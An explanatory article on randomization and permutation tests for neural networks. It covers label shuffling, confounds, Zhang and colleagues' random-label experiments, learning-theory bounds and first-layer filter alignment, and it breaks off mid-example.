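# Randomization tests of what convolutional networks learn

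## Convolutional networks and the logic of a randomization test

A convolutional network is a neural network whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Such networks are used mostly to classify images, taking in pixel values and producing one score per category. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters so that the correct category gets the highest score for as many training images as possible, but nobody specifies what the filters should respond to. If a network separates photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, its accuracy alone does not show whether it uses the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur, or the grass that most of the dogs in the collection stand on.

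Researchers have tried two ways of finding out what convolutional networks learn. One is to make images from the network and inspect them. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly matter for one prediction, and a feature visualisation is an image synthesised or selected because it strongly excites one unit. The other way is to break something on purpose and measure the effect. In deep learning, a randomization test uses randomness to destroy one chosen relationship (such as that between images and labels, or between pixels and their positions), keeps the rest fixed as far as possible, and compares the result with the unbroken case. The randomized version is the null condition, which lacks the relationship under study. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on random labels and called their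 method "a variant of the well-known randomization test" of statistics.

Pictures are easier to understand than accuracy figures, but they can look convincing for reasons unrelated to learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, collects reports of interpretability methods that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A null condition gives the observer something to compare an impressive result with.

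### A convolution by hand

Suppose a grey-scale image is five by five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Its two left columns are black and the other three are white, so every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A three-by-three filter has −1 throughout its left column, 0 throughout the middle and 1 throughout the right. Applying the filter to a patch of the image means multiplying each filter number by the pixel beneath it and adding the nine products. In the leftmost patch, each row is 0, 0, 1 and contributes 1, so the sum is 3. One step to the right, each row is 0, 1, 1 and the sum is again 3. After another step, each row is 1, 1, 1, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the sum is 0.

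The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so its outputs form a three-by-three grid in which every row is 3, 3, 0. This grid is the filter's feature map, and the high values mark a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. A real layer has many filters, each with its own feature map. The network usually replaces negative values in these maps with zero before the next layer applies its filters to the whole stack.

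The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. In the first layer of the example, that region is three by three pixels. Applying a second three-by-three filter to the feature map produces a single number that depends on all 25 pixels. Receptive fields therefore grow with depth even though every filter stays small.

The feature map was smaller than the image because the filter cannot extend past the edge. Designers usually prevent this by zero-padding, which means adding a border of zeros before the convolution. The border also introduces some information about position. With padding, the middle rows of the feature map are 0, 3, 3, 0, −3, and the last value comes from the contrast between the white pixels and the added black border. Even an entirely white image would give 3 at the left margin and −3 at the right.

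Pooling replaces several values with one. Global average pooling, its most drastic form, replaces each feature map with its mean. The mean of the unpadded map above is 2. If the edge in the image moves one pixel to the right, each row of the map becomes 0, 3, 3, and the mean is still 2. Shuffling the nine values of the map doesn't change the mean either. The layers after pooling can therefore use how strongly the filter responded overall, but not where it responded. Shuffling the 25 pixels before the convolution does change the filter's sums, because the filter combines only neighbouring pixels.

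### The permutation test in statistics

The statistical randomization test goes back to R. A. Fisher in the 1930s. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) describe his two standard examples in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*. In the first, the null hypothesis is that a lady cannot tell whether the tea or the milk went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 possible orders. If the null hypothesis is true, she picks out all four milk-first cups with probability 1/70, or 1.4%, however she guesses, because the experimenter chose the order at random. She gets at least three right with probability 17/70, about 24%, so that result would be only weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

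The second example compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, who were not randomly assigned to their groups. If both samples come from one population, as the null hypothesis states, the 200 heights are exchangeable, meaning that permuting them does not change their joint distribution. Under this hypothesis, the actual division into English and French is one of many equally probable divisions. The test permutes the labels repeatedly, recomputes the difference between the two means each time, and compares the actual difference with the permuted ones.

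Hemerik and Goeman would use "randomization test" for the tea example and "permutation test" for the heights example. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) observes that few people make this distinction, partly because the two tests coincide in the simplest textbook design. On the strict definitions, shuffling the labels of an existing image collection is a permutation test, because no experimenter assigned the labels at random. One practical consequence of the distinction is that a permutation test is valid only if the permitted permutations form a group in the algebraic sense, which must include the permutation that leaves the data unchanged. Some biologists have used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each sample into the other. Hemerik and Goeman warn that this tends to produce far too many false positives.

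In practice one draws a limited number of permutations at random. Let m be that number, and let b be the number of permutations that do at least as well as the real data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the p-value as

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the distribution that produced the m permuted results, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer permuted results match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). The added 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when the formula is exact, which is roughly when no permutation repeats another or the original. If repeats can occur, the formula is slightly conservative.

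Many published analyses used b/m instead, which is too small and can even be zero. With 100 permutations and a threshold of 0.01, b/m gives a false positive rate of 2/101, about twice the intended rate. Phipson and Smyth worried chiefly about genetics, where the error compounds across many tests. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if there were no real differences, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those zeros.

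### One hundred shuffles of EEG labels

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, applies the formula to large pretrained neural network models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. These are transformers and related sequence models, not convolutional networks, but the logic of the test does not depend on the architecture. Zare froze each network and trained a readout (also called a probe), a small model that predicts some quantity from the frozen network's internal outputs. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the readout ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

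For the permutation test, Zare shuffled the labels 100 times and refitted the readout after each shuffle. The table shows four of the six results. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the p-values.

| Task | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels (mean ± SD) | p | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 | 0 |
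| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 | 1 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 | 9 |

The p-value 0.0099 is 1/101, the smallest that 100 permutations can give, so it reveals little about the size of an effect. The seizure and Alzheimer's results share this p-value, although the seizure result lies 29 standard deviations above its shuffled mean and the Alzheimer's result between four and five. In the last row, nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the true diagnoses. The AUROC of 0.670 is not clearly above chance, because the shuffled scores vary widely with only 59 participants.

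The rows also differ in how Zare shuffled the labels. Each epilepsy patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so labels could move between segments from the same patient. A dementia diagnosis applies to all of a person's segments, about 200 on average, so Zare permuted the diagnoses across participants and copied each participant's new label to all of their segments. Shuffling segment by segment would have treated the 13,170 segments from 65 people as independent observations. They are not exchangeable, and the null distribution would probably have been much too narrow.

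### What a small p-value leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the labels are connected to the inputs in some way, but not how. Suppose most of the patients in a study are old and most of the healthy controls are young. A classifier may then score well by picking up signs of age. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between diagnosis and age as well as the link between diagnosis and signs of disease, so performance falls to chance whether the classifier had learned the disease or the confound.

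*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) measures confounding in a Parkinson's study that recorded people's walking through their phones. The healthy participants were mostly younger than the patients, and age and sex affect how people walk. Two standard classifiers reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) above 0.81, well above the 0.5 on which an ordinary permutation test's null distribution is centred. The researchers then shuffled diagnoses only within groups of similar age and the same sex, which preserved the association between diagnosis and these confounders but removed any other link between diagnosis and gait. The null distribution moved up to about 0.7, which is what the classifiers scored when they could learn nothing about Parkinson's beyond what age and sex imply.

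To estimate performance without confounding, Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured how far the observed score was above the center of the restricted null, in units of that null's spread. They then added the same number of units to 0.5, using the ordinary null's spread as the unit, and got an estimate of about 0.66. When they instead matched patients and controls for age and sex, the restricted null was again centered at 0.5, as expected.

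The restricted test works only for confounds that researchers have identified and recorded in enough detail. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues divided age into only two bands, they found a much lower null, because a good deal of the age signal remained within each band, where the test did not control for it.

Zare writes that none of the permutation analyses is "a test against every leakage or confounding mechanism". Another result in the same study shows why this caution is warranted. A readout from each of the five models identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. When the dataset labels were shuffled, the average AUROC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. This permutation result is very clear, but the datasets differ in recording equipment, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, and the test cannot show which of these differences the readout detected.

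Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar control. They trained a convolutional network on structural brain scans of 108 people to predict which of two people had scored higher on a test of mental rotation. The loss (the error that training minimises) fell on both training and test participants when they used the true scores, but rose on the test participants when they shuffled the scores, even though it still fell on the training participants. They conclude that the performance reflects "genuine neuroanatomical signal, rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations".

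The part about memorization seems fair, since memorized training scores do not help with new people, but the rest does not follow. A scan may reveal a person's age, sex, head size and how still they lay. If any of these correlates with mental rotation scores in this sample, the network could use it to predict the true scores but not the shuffled ones, which would produce the same loss curves. The narrower claim in the caption to the same result, that subject identity and random noise do not drive the performance, is closer to what the control supports. Shuffling scores within sex and age bands would have tested the stronger claim better, though 108 people do not allow for many bands.

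### Choosing what to break

The null hypothesis depends on what the experimenter shuffles, even when the data and the classifier stay the same. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two such tests. Permuting the labels tests whether the classifier has found any real class structure. Permuting each feature's values separately within a class tests whether the classifier exploits dependencies between features, because it keeps each feature as informative on its own but destroys their joint patterns.

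In a neural network, an experimenter can randomize not only the labels but also the input images, the feature maps, or the weights. Randomizing the weights gives a null condition that classical statistics had no need for, in which the same architecture processes the same data but has learned nothing. Zare also ran this control on the seizure task. The readout scored 0.793 on the pretrained REVE model and averaged 0.691 on three copies with random weights, while shuffled labels gave 0.502. So the readout does pick up something related to seizures, but an untrained network provides most of its margin over chance. On a Korean hospital's recordings, where the task was to separate healthy people from two grades of cognitive decline, the random copies scored higher than the pretrained model, 0.667 against 0.570. Permuting the labels would not have revealed either result. *The Dead Salmons of AI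 Interpretability* recommends making such comparisons routinely and mentions milder versions, such as re-randomizing a single block of the network.

An experimenter can randomize the training data, the test data, or both. Randomizing the training data changes what the network can learn, while randomizing only the test data leaves the trained network unchanged and tests what its predictions depend on.

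The pixels of an image can be shuffled with either a fixed permutation, which is the same for every image, or a fresh permutation for each image. A fixed permutation always moves the top left pixel to the same new place. It preserves all the information, and somebody who knew the permutation could undo it, but it destroys the neighbourhood structure on which convolution relies. Fresh permutations destroy the information about place and leave only what survives any rearrangement, such as the proportion of dark pixels. Zhang and colleagues used both, under the easily confused names "shuffled pixels" (fixed) and "random pixels" (fresh).

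### Four different findings

Depending on these choices, an experiment can support one of four claims about a network and a property of images. The example used here is the grass behind the dogs.

- Can fit: the architecture can be trained to fit it. If one labels the photographs by background instead of by animal and the network reaches a low training error, the architecture is able to represent that distinction.
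- Recoverable: a readout can extract it. A small model trained on the frozen feature maps of the dog-and-cat network predicts whether there is grass in the picture.
- Used: removing it at test time lowers accuracy. One swaps backgrounds at random among the test photographs, and the trained network makes more mistakes.
- Needed: a network trained without it does worse. One swaps the backgrounds before training, trains a new network, and the new network stays below the old one.

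None of the first three guarantees the next. A network that can fit random labels may not treat true labels in the same way. A readout may recover the grass from feature maps even if the later layers do not use it to tell dogs from cats. As Zare's random copies show, a readout can sometimes recover much from a network that has learned nothing. A network may also use the grass without needing it, because a second network trained without the grass might learn to use the ears and do just as well.

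The test for whether a network uses a feature can also mislead in both directions. Pasting a dog onto a kitchen floor may lower accuracy because the picture is odd, not because the grass is missing. Accuracy may also hold up even though the network uses the grass, if a second pathway makes up for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination (several mechanisms, each sufficient alone) and describes it as a deeper problem than ordinary statistical error.

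In the brain-scan study, Rashidi and colleagues tested whether any single brain region was needed. They removed one of 60 regions at a time and retrained the later part of the network, which compares two people. All 60 reduced versions still reached a test accuracy of around 90%, so no single region was indispensable at that stage. After narrowing the set to eight regions, they trained 600 models on random sets of eight for comparison, and these did worse. The random sets provide a proper null distribution, although the chosen regions had an advantage if the same held-out participants were used both to select and to score them.

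Most randomization experiments on neural networks use far fewer than 600 null models. They compare a broken condition with an unbroken one, as a randomization test does, but compute no p-value. One obvious reason is that training a large image classifier 100 times takes far more computation than refitting a small readout 100 times. With a single shuffled run, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however wide the gap between the conditions; reaching 0.05 takes 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The evidence then has to come from the size of the gap, from a chance level known in advance (10% with ten equally common classes), and from repeating the training with different random starting weights. A finding of the "can fit" type doesn't need a p-value anyway, because it concerns how the network behaves in the null condition itself.

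## Training on random labels

The best-known finding of the "can fit" type comes from training on labels that carry no information. In a 2017 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why large image classifiers generalize, that is, why they do nearly as well on new images as on their training images. These networks have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, so they should have room to memorize. The usual explanation was that the architecture or a regularizer (any device that discourages overfitting during training) nevertheless limits a network to a modest set of functions. If that were true, the network should fail to fit labels assigned at random.

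### Six versions of the training data

Most of the experiments use CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Of these, 50,000 serve for training. Zhang and colleagues compared six conditions:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has probability p of getting a new label, drawn uniformly from the ten classes. The draw sometimes hits the correct class, so at p = 0.5 about 55% of the labels are still right.
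- Random labels: every image gets a random label.
- Shuffled pixels: a fixed permutation, in training and test images alike.
- Random pixels: a fresh permutation for each image.
- Gaussian: random noise with the mean and variance of the original images replaces every pixel.

The random labels stayed the same throughout training. A picture of a dog labeled "airplane" had that label in every pass through the data, so a network could fit the labels if it could tell the 50,000 pictures apart.

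Two of the four main networks for CIFAR10 were convolutional. One was a small version of Inception, which runs one-by-one and three-by-three filters side by side. The other was a small version of AlexNet, which has two convolutional stages followed by ordinary layers. The remaining two networks were multilayer perceptrons, which have no filters and connect every unit to the whole previous layer. The ImageNet experiments used the full-size Inception V3 and a training set of 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes.

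All networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on a small batch of examples. The hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose by hand, such as the size of the adjustments) stayed the same when the labels changed. The networks' success in fitting random labels is stronger evidence that they can memorize because nobody had tuned the settings for memorizing.

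### What the networks fitted

The table gives the CIFAR10 results, in per cent, for networks trained without explicit regularizers. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
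| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels had to be about 10%, since the training labels have no connection with the test labels. The surprising result is that Small Inception still reached about 100% training accuracy. Its gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random labels, though the architecture, images and settings were the same.

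The table also shows that an architecture's ability to fit random labels reveals little about its merits. The larger perceptron fits random labels as well as Inception does, but trails it by 33 points on true labels. The random-label results therefore don't show what convolution contributes to recognising photographs.

On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted the random labels of 95.20% of the training images, or more than 1.2 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have raised the training accuracy to 100%.

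With partially corrupted labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the level increased. At intermediate levels, a network therefore fits the wrong labels while still learning enough from the correct ones to do better than chance on new images.

Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss hardly moved at first, then fell quickly after several passes through the data. It began to fall sooner when the images were noise (random pixels or Gaussian) than when real photographs carried random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because noise images are more separated from each other, though they did not test it. Two photographs of similar frogs may carry the labels "ship" and "cat". Most of the features that push the network towards "ship" on one also do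 so on the other, so it has to find a small difference and amplify it. Noise images do not come in such similar pairs. With independent noise at each of the 2,352 inputs (28 by 28 pixels after cropping, in three colours), the distance between two images varies by only about 1.5% from pair to pair.

For the three conditions that alter the pixels, the paper reports how the training loss fell but gives no test accuracy. These runs show that a convolutional network can fit images that have lost their spatial structure. How well the network then classifies new images is a question for later experiments with permuted pixels.

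### Regularizers on and off

Regularizers may normally prevent memorization, and most of the randomized runs left them out. Zhang and colleagues examined three: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training; and data augmentation, which replaces each training image with randomly altered versions of itself, such as crops or mirror images.

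Networks trained on true labels still generalized without regularizers, though their accuracy dropped considerably on ImageNet. Small Inception fell from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR10 when its two regularizers, random cropping and weight decay, were turned off. Inception V3 fell from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet without regularizers, but reached 72.95% with data augmentation alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularizers help but are not the fundamental reason for generalization. That seems fair for a network that still gets 60% right among 1,000 classes, although 18 points is a large loss.

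The regularizers mostly failed to prevent networks from fitting random labels. Inception V3 reached 91.18% training accuracy with dropout and weight decay and 87.81% with weight decay alone, although one would expect adding dropout to lower accuracy. The paper gives one number per setting and doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences of a few points are probably weak evidence. With data augmentation, small Inception still reached more than 99% training accuracy on CIFAR10 with random labels. For these runs, however, the researchers changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999 (apparently the one that shrinks the learning rate) and trained for longer, so the claim that the hyperparameters were unchanged doesn't apply to them.

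AlexNet is an exception. With default weight decay, a standard regularizer, it reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels but failed to converge on random ones. The paper mentions this failure but reports no runs with weaker decay or longer training, which might show how easily it could be overcome.

### Rademacher complexity

The experiment resembles a quantity that learning theorists had long used to measure the flexibility of a class of functions. Take n fixed inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each, giving signs σ₁, …, σₙ that are +1 or −1. Let H be a class of classifiers h that also output +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H is

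R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 if the classifier agrees with the coin toss and −1 if it doesn't, so a classifier that agrees on a fraction a of the inputs has an average product of 2a − 1. The supremum takes the classifier in H that best matches the coin tosses, and the expectation averages over all possible tosses.

If H contains a single classifier, the complexity is 0, because the classifier matches half the coins on average. If H contains two classifiers, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, and there are four inputs, the best score depends on how the coins land. With probability 1/8, all four land the same way and one classifier scores 1. With probability 1/2, they split three to one and the better classifier scores 0.5. Otherwise they split evenly and both classifiers score 0. The complexity is therefore 1/8 ×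 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.375. If H can produce every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1, the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues used ten classes instead of two, but if five of the classes count as +1 and the other five as −1, random classes become random signs, and a network that fits the classes also fits the signs. The definition averages over all possible sets of coin tosses while the experiment uses only one, but this difference matters little. Changing one sign among 50,000 changes the best score by at most 2/50,000, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a single draw differs from the average by more than 0.02 with probability below 1 in 10,000. One successful run is therefore good evidence that the complexity is close to 1.

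The quantity matters because it appears in a bound on the true error, which is the error rate on new data from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every h in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R̂ₙ(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If a class has complexity 0.05 and the classifier makes no training errors, its true error is at most about 7%. With complexity 1, the bound is 1.018, which holds for every classifier because no error rate can exceed 1, so it gives no information about the network. The VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a class can produce every possible labelling, has the same problem.

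The uniform stability of a training algorithm is the largest change in the loss on any example that replacing one training example can cause, over all possible training sets. Hardt and Recht, two of Zhang's co-authors, prove in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that the expected gap between training and test error never exceeds this quantity. But these training sets include ones with random labels, where small Inception has a gap of about 0.90. Its uniform stability must therefore be at least roughly 0.90, which makes the bound useless for the true labels, where the gap is 0.14.

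### Three points and eight weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels whatever. It has two layers and 2n + d weights, where n is the number of data points and d the number of values in each. For an input x it computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

The network uses d weights to reduce the input x to one number, a·x. Each of the n hidden units subtracts its own threshold bⱼ from that number and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden units' values, weighted by wⱼ.

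Take the three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and give them the arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1. With a = (1, 3), the points collapse to 1, 3 and 5. Now place the thresholds so that exactly one lies below the first number and one lies in each gap, for instance at 0, 2 and 4. The hidden units then give:

| Point | a·x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
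| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the zeros, we can solve for the output weights one at a time. The first row gives w₁ = 1. The second gives 3 + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −3. The third gives 5 − 9 + w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 5. The network has two weights in a, three thresholds and three output weights, for a total of 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

Fitting different labels only requires changing the output weights. For labels 0, 1 and 1, the weights are 0, 1 and −2. The procedure works for any number of distinct points because each new point activates one more unit, whose output weight can be set to fit that point's label. But a perfect fit does little to guarantee sensible outputs at new points. For example, the network built for labels 1, 0 and 1 outputs 4 − 6 = −2 at the new point (1, 1), which collapses to 4. This output is far from both 0 and 1.

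For CIFAR10, 2n + d comes to 102,352 weights, and small Inception has 16 times as many. This doesn't prove that Inception can fit every labelling, because the theorem concerns a different, extremely wide network. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiments show that gradient descent finds such weights in convolutional networks of ordinary size.

### The dispute over learning theory

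Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data. It is less clear whether this undermines learning theory, since no experiment can refute a theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the classical theory remains correct but doesn't apply to these networks. If the class of functions is simple, the theory guarantees a small gap between performance on training data and on new data, whatever distribution the data come from. A network with a complex class has no such guarantee and may still generalize well on photographs, but one can no longer explain this by saying that its class is simple.

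Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why random labels rule out an obvious defence of that explanation, namely that gradient descent may reach only a small, simple part of the huge class of functions the architecture can express. If the reachable class were simple, training error and true error would have to be close for any labels. With random labels the true error is 90%, so the training error would also have to be high, but it is zero.

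The argument is convincing if one fixes the class of functions before looking at the labels. But gradient descent might reach complicated functions only when it needs them to fit the labels, and settle on simpler ones when the labels are true. Some bounds can exploit such a difference because they depend on the trained network. A margin bound, for example, depends on how decisively the network separates the classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention an observation by the machine learning theorist Belkin that the case against the classical bounds does not yet rule out such bounds.

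*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes how random labels have since become a standard check on new measures meant to explain generalization. Such a measure should at least differ between a network that memorized and one that learned. Passing this check has not been enough to show that a measure explains generalization. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary on Zhang's paper, cites a later study in which the correlation between such measures and generalization was "pretty weak". According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, norm and margin bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Some bounds that rely on compressing the trained network are informative, but only when the networks that fit the data are compressible, which already assumes something about the data.

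Another reply is that the puzzle is neither new nor special to deep networks. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work in the 1990s and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) points out that random forests and AdaBoost, two older methods that combine many simple classifiers, also reach their best test error on many tasks while fitting the training data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues themselves fitted all the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, exactly by solving one large system of linear equations instead of training a deep network, and the test error was only 1.2%.

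Many solutions fit the digits exactly, and in linear models gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest weights). This suggests an explanation in which training itself favours simple functions. However, when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6% even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

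Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a general objection based on this kind of difficulty. Newer accounts hold that training selects the simplest function that fits the data, where "simplest" may mean smallest norm, greatest smoothness or shortest description. A theorem connects simplicity with generalization for classes of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and how simple a function appears depends on the language used to describe it. They conclude that the word "simplicity" hides an unargued assumption about which functions are good, though they say they have not surveyed every result. The MNIST norms support their objection, at least for comparisons between different representations of the same images.

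*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) attributes the apparent paradox to a difference in assumptions between theory and practice, and derives guarantees from validation data, which are images held back from training. Such guarantees can be tight. For a fixed classifier and 10,000 held-back images, a standard inequality in Hardt and Recht's textbook implies with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This works for any network, however large, but it doesn't explain why the measured error is low. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite of Google Brain told Communications of the ACM that held-out data are precise but, as an explanation, "essentially silent". She would like a theory between this and the general bounds that ignore the details of the data.

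In 2016 Zhang and colleagues wrote that their observations rule out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as possible explanations of how these networks generalize. They were somewhat more guarded in an updated 2021 reprint, quoted by Sterkenburg and colleagues, where they wrote that the "prescriptive and descriptive value" of the classical theories "remains debated". The later claim seems safer, because the experiment rules out explanations that would apply equally to true and random labels, but not those that depend on what the network found in the data.

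### Which features the network holds

Random labels remove only the connection between images and labels, so the experiment shows what this architecture and optimiser can fit without it. Hardt and Recht further conclude that proving gradient descent reaches zero training error would not by itself explain good test accuracy, because gradient descent also reaches zero training error on random labels, from which no model can generalize.

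A network trained on random labels has no rule to find, so its memorizing does not show that a network trained on true labels memorizes too. After training on true labels, Small Inception classifies 85.75% of new images correctly. Memorized labels alone would leave it near 10%, so it must have learned something that carries over from the training set. The random-label test cannot show whether it learned shape, texture or background. Nor can the test show how many training images the network fits by rule and how many by rote, because training accuracy is 100% either way. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examines whether networks use similar memorization on real data.

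The usual experiment has the drawback of measuring memorization in one network and generalization in another. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) avoids this by training one convolutional network to predict both the true class and a random label for each image at the same time. Researchers can then discourage the network from learning the random labels and measure how its accuracy on the true classes changes.

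"Memorizing" may also be a misleading word for what happens under random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) uses random-label training to study memorization, but cautions that a network need not store each pair of image and label separately. The photographs keep their edges, colours and textures when the labels are randomized, and these regularities can still shape what the network learns.

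## What a network learns from random labels

Researchers use networks trained on random labels as a null condition in other experiments, for instance to check whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned about its classes. If the random-label network has learned features from the photographs, it is a different kind of baseline from a network that has learned nothing.

### Photographs against noise

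*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* compares training on real data with training on random labels and on images of Gaussian noise. One experiment measures how much the examples differ in difficulty. The researchers trained a small perceptron for one pass through the data 100 times, each with new starting weights, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples are equally hard, the counts should vary only by chance. With an error probability of 0.9, for instance, the mean count would be 90 and the standard deviation √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.

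With noise images, how often the network got each example right across runs varied only as much as chance would predict. With real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, presumably because some examples fit simple patterns that it picks up early. Real images with random labels varied much less than real data, but still more than chance would predict. The researchers take this as a sign that the network uses patterns shared between images even when the labels are random. They also show first-layer filters from a convolutional network trained on random CIFAR10 labels, but this evidence is weak because they give only a picture and no measurement.

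The researchers measured the proportion of validation images whose predicted class they could change by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the same convolutional architecture, this proportion was higher after training on random labels or noise, which suggests a more complicated boundary between the classes. When only some of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) randomized half the labels of a texture collection and similarly found that Inception V3 fitted the correctly labelled half sooner.

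*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* also qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularizers mostly fail to prevent memorization. Its experiments on CIFAR10 covered many strengths of each regularizer, with dropout rates of up to 0.9. Well-chosen dropout limited training accuracy on random labels with little loss of validation accuracy on true labels.

### Why the first filters follow the images

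*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) explains mathematically what the first layer learns. A three-by-three filter on a colour image acts on 27 pixel values at a time, so each patch of the image is a list of 27 numbers. The covariance matrix of the patches, Σₓ, has 27 rows and 27 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th values across all patches, after the average patch has been subtracted from each. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so many of these averages are large.

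An eigenvector of Σₓ is a pattern v for which Σₓv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the patches along v. Variation along different eigenvectors is uncorrelated. In five-by-five patches from CIFAR10, the largest eigenvalue is 12.3 and the next is 1.45, so a single pattern, probably overall brightness, accounts for most of the variation.

The first-layer filters also have a covariance matrix, Σ_w, taken across many hypothetical training runs, each with new starting weights, new images and new random labels. Maennel and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the eigenvectors of Σₓ are also eigenvectors of Σ_w, a property they call alignment.

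The proof relies on symmetry. A filter w affects the rest of the network only through its dot products with patches, w·x. Mirroring all the filters and patches in the same way leaves these products unchanged, so the network's outputs and loss also stay the same. If gradient descent would move a filter to some point, it therefore moves the mirrored filter to the mirror image of that point.

A mirroring that leaves the distribution of patches unchanged also leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged, because the starting weights have no preferred direction. The labels are independent of the images, so any set of labels is as likely to occur with the mirrored images as with the originals. Every training run therefore has an equally likely mirrored run, so the distribution of trained filters must have the same symmetry as the distribution of patches.

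Suppose that a patch has only two neighbouring pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8:

Σₓ = [ 1  0.8 ; 0.8  1 ].

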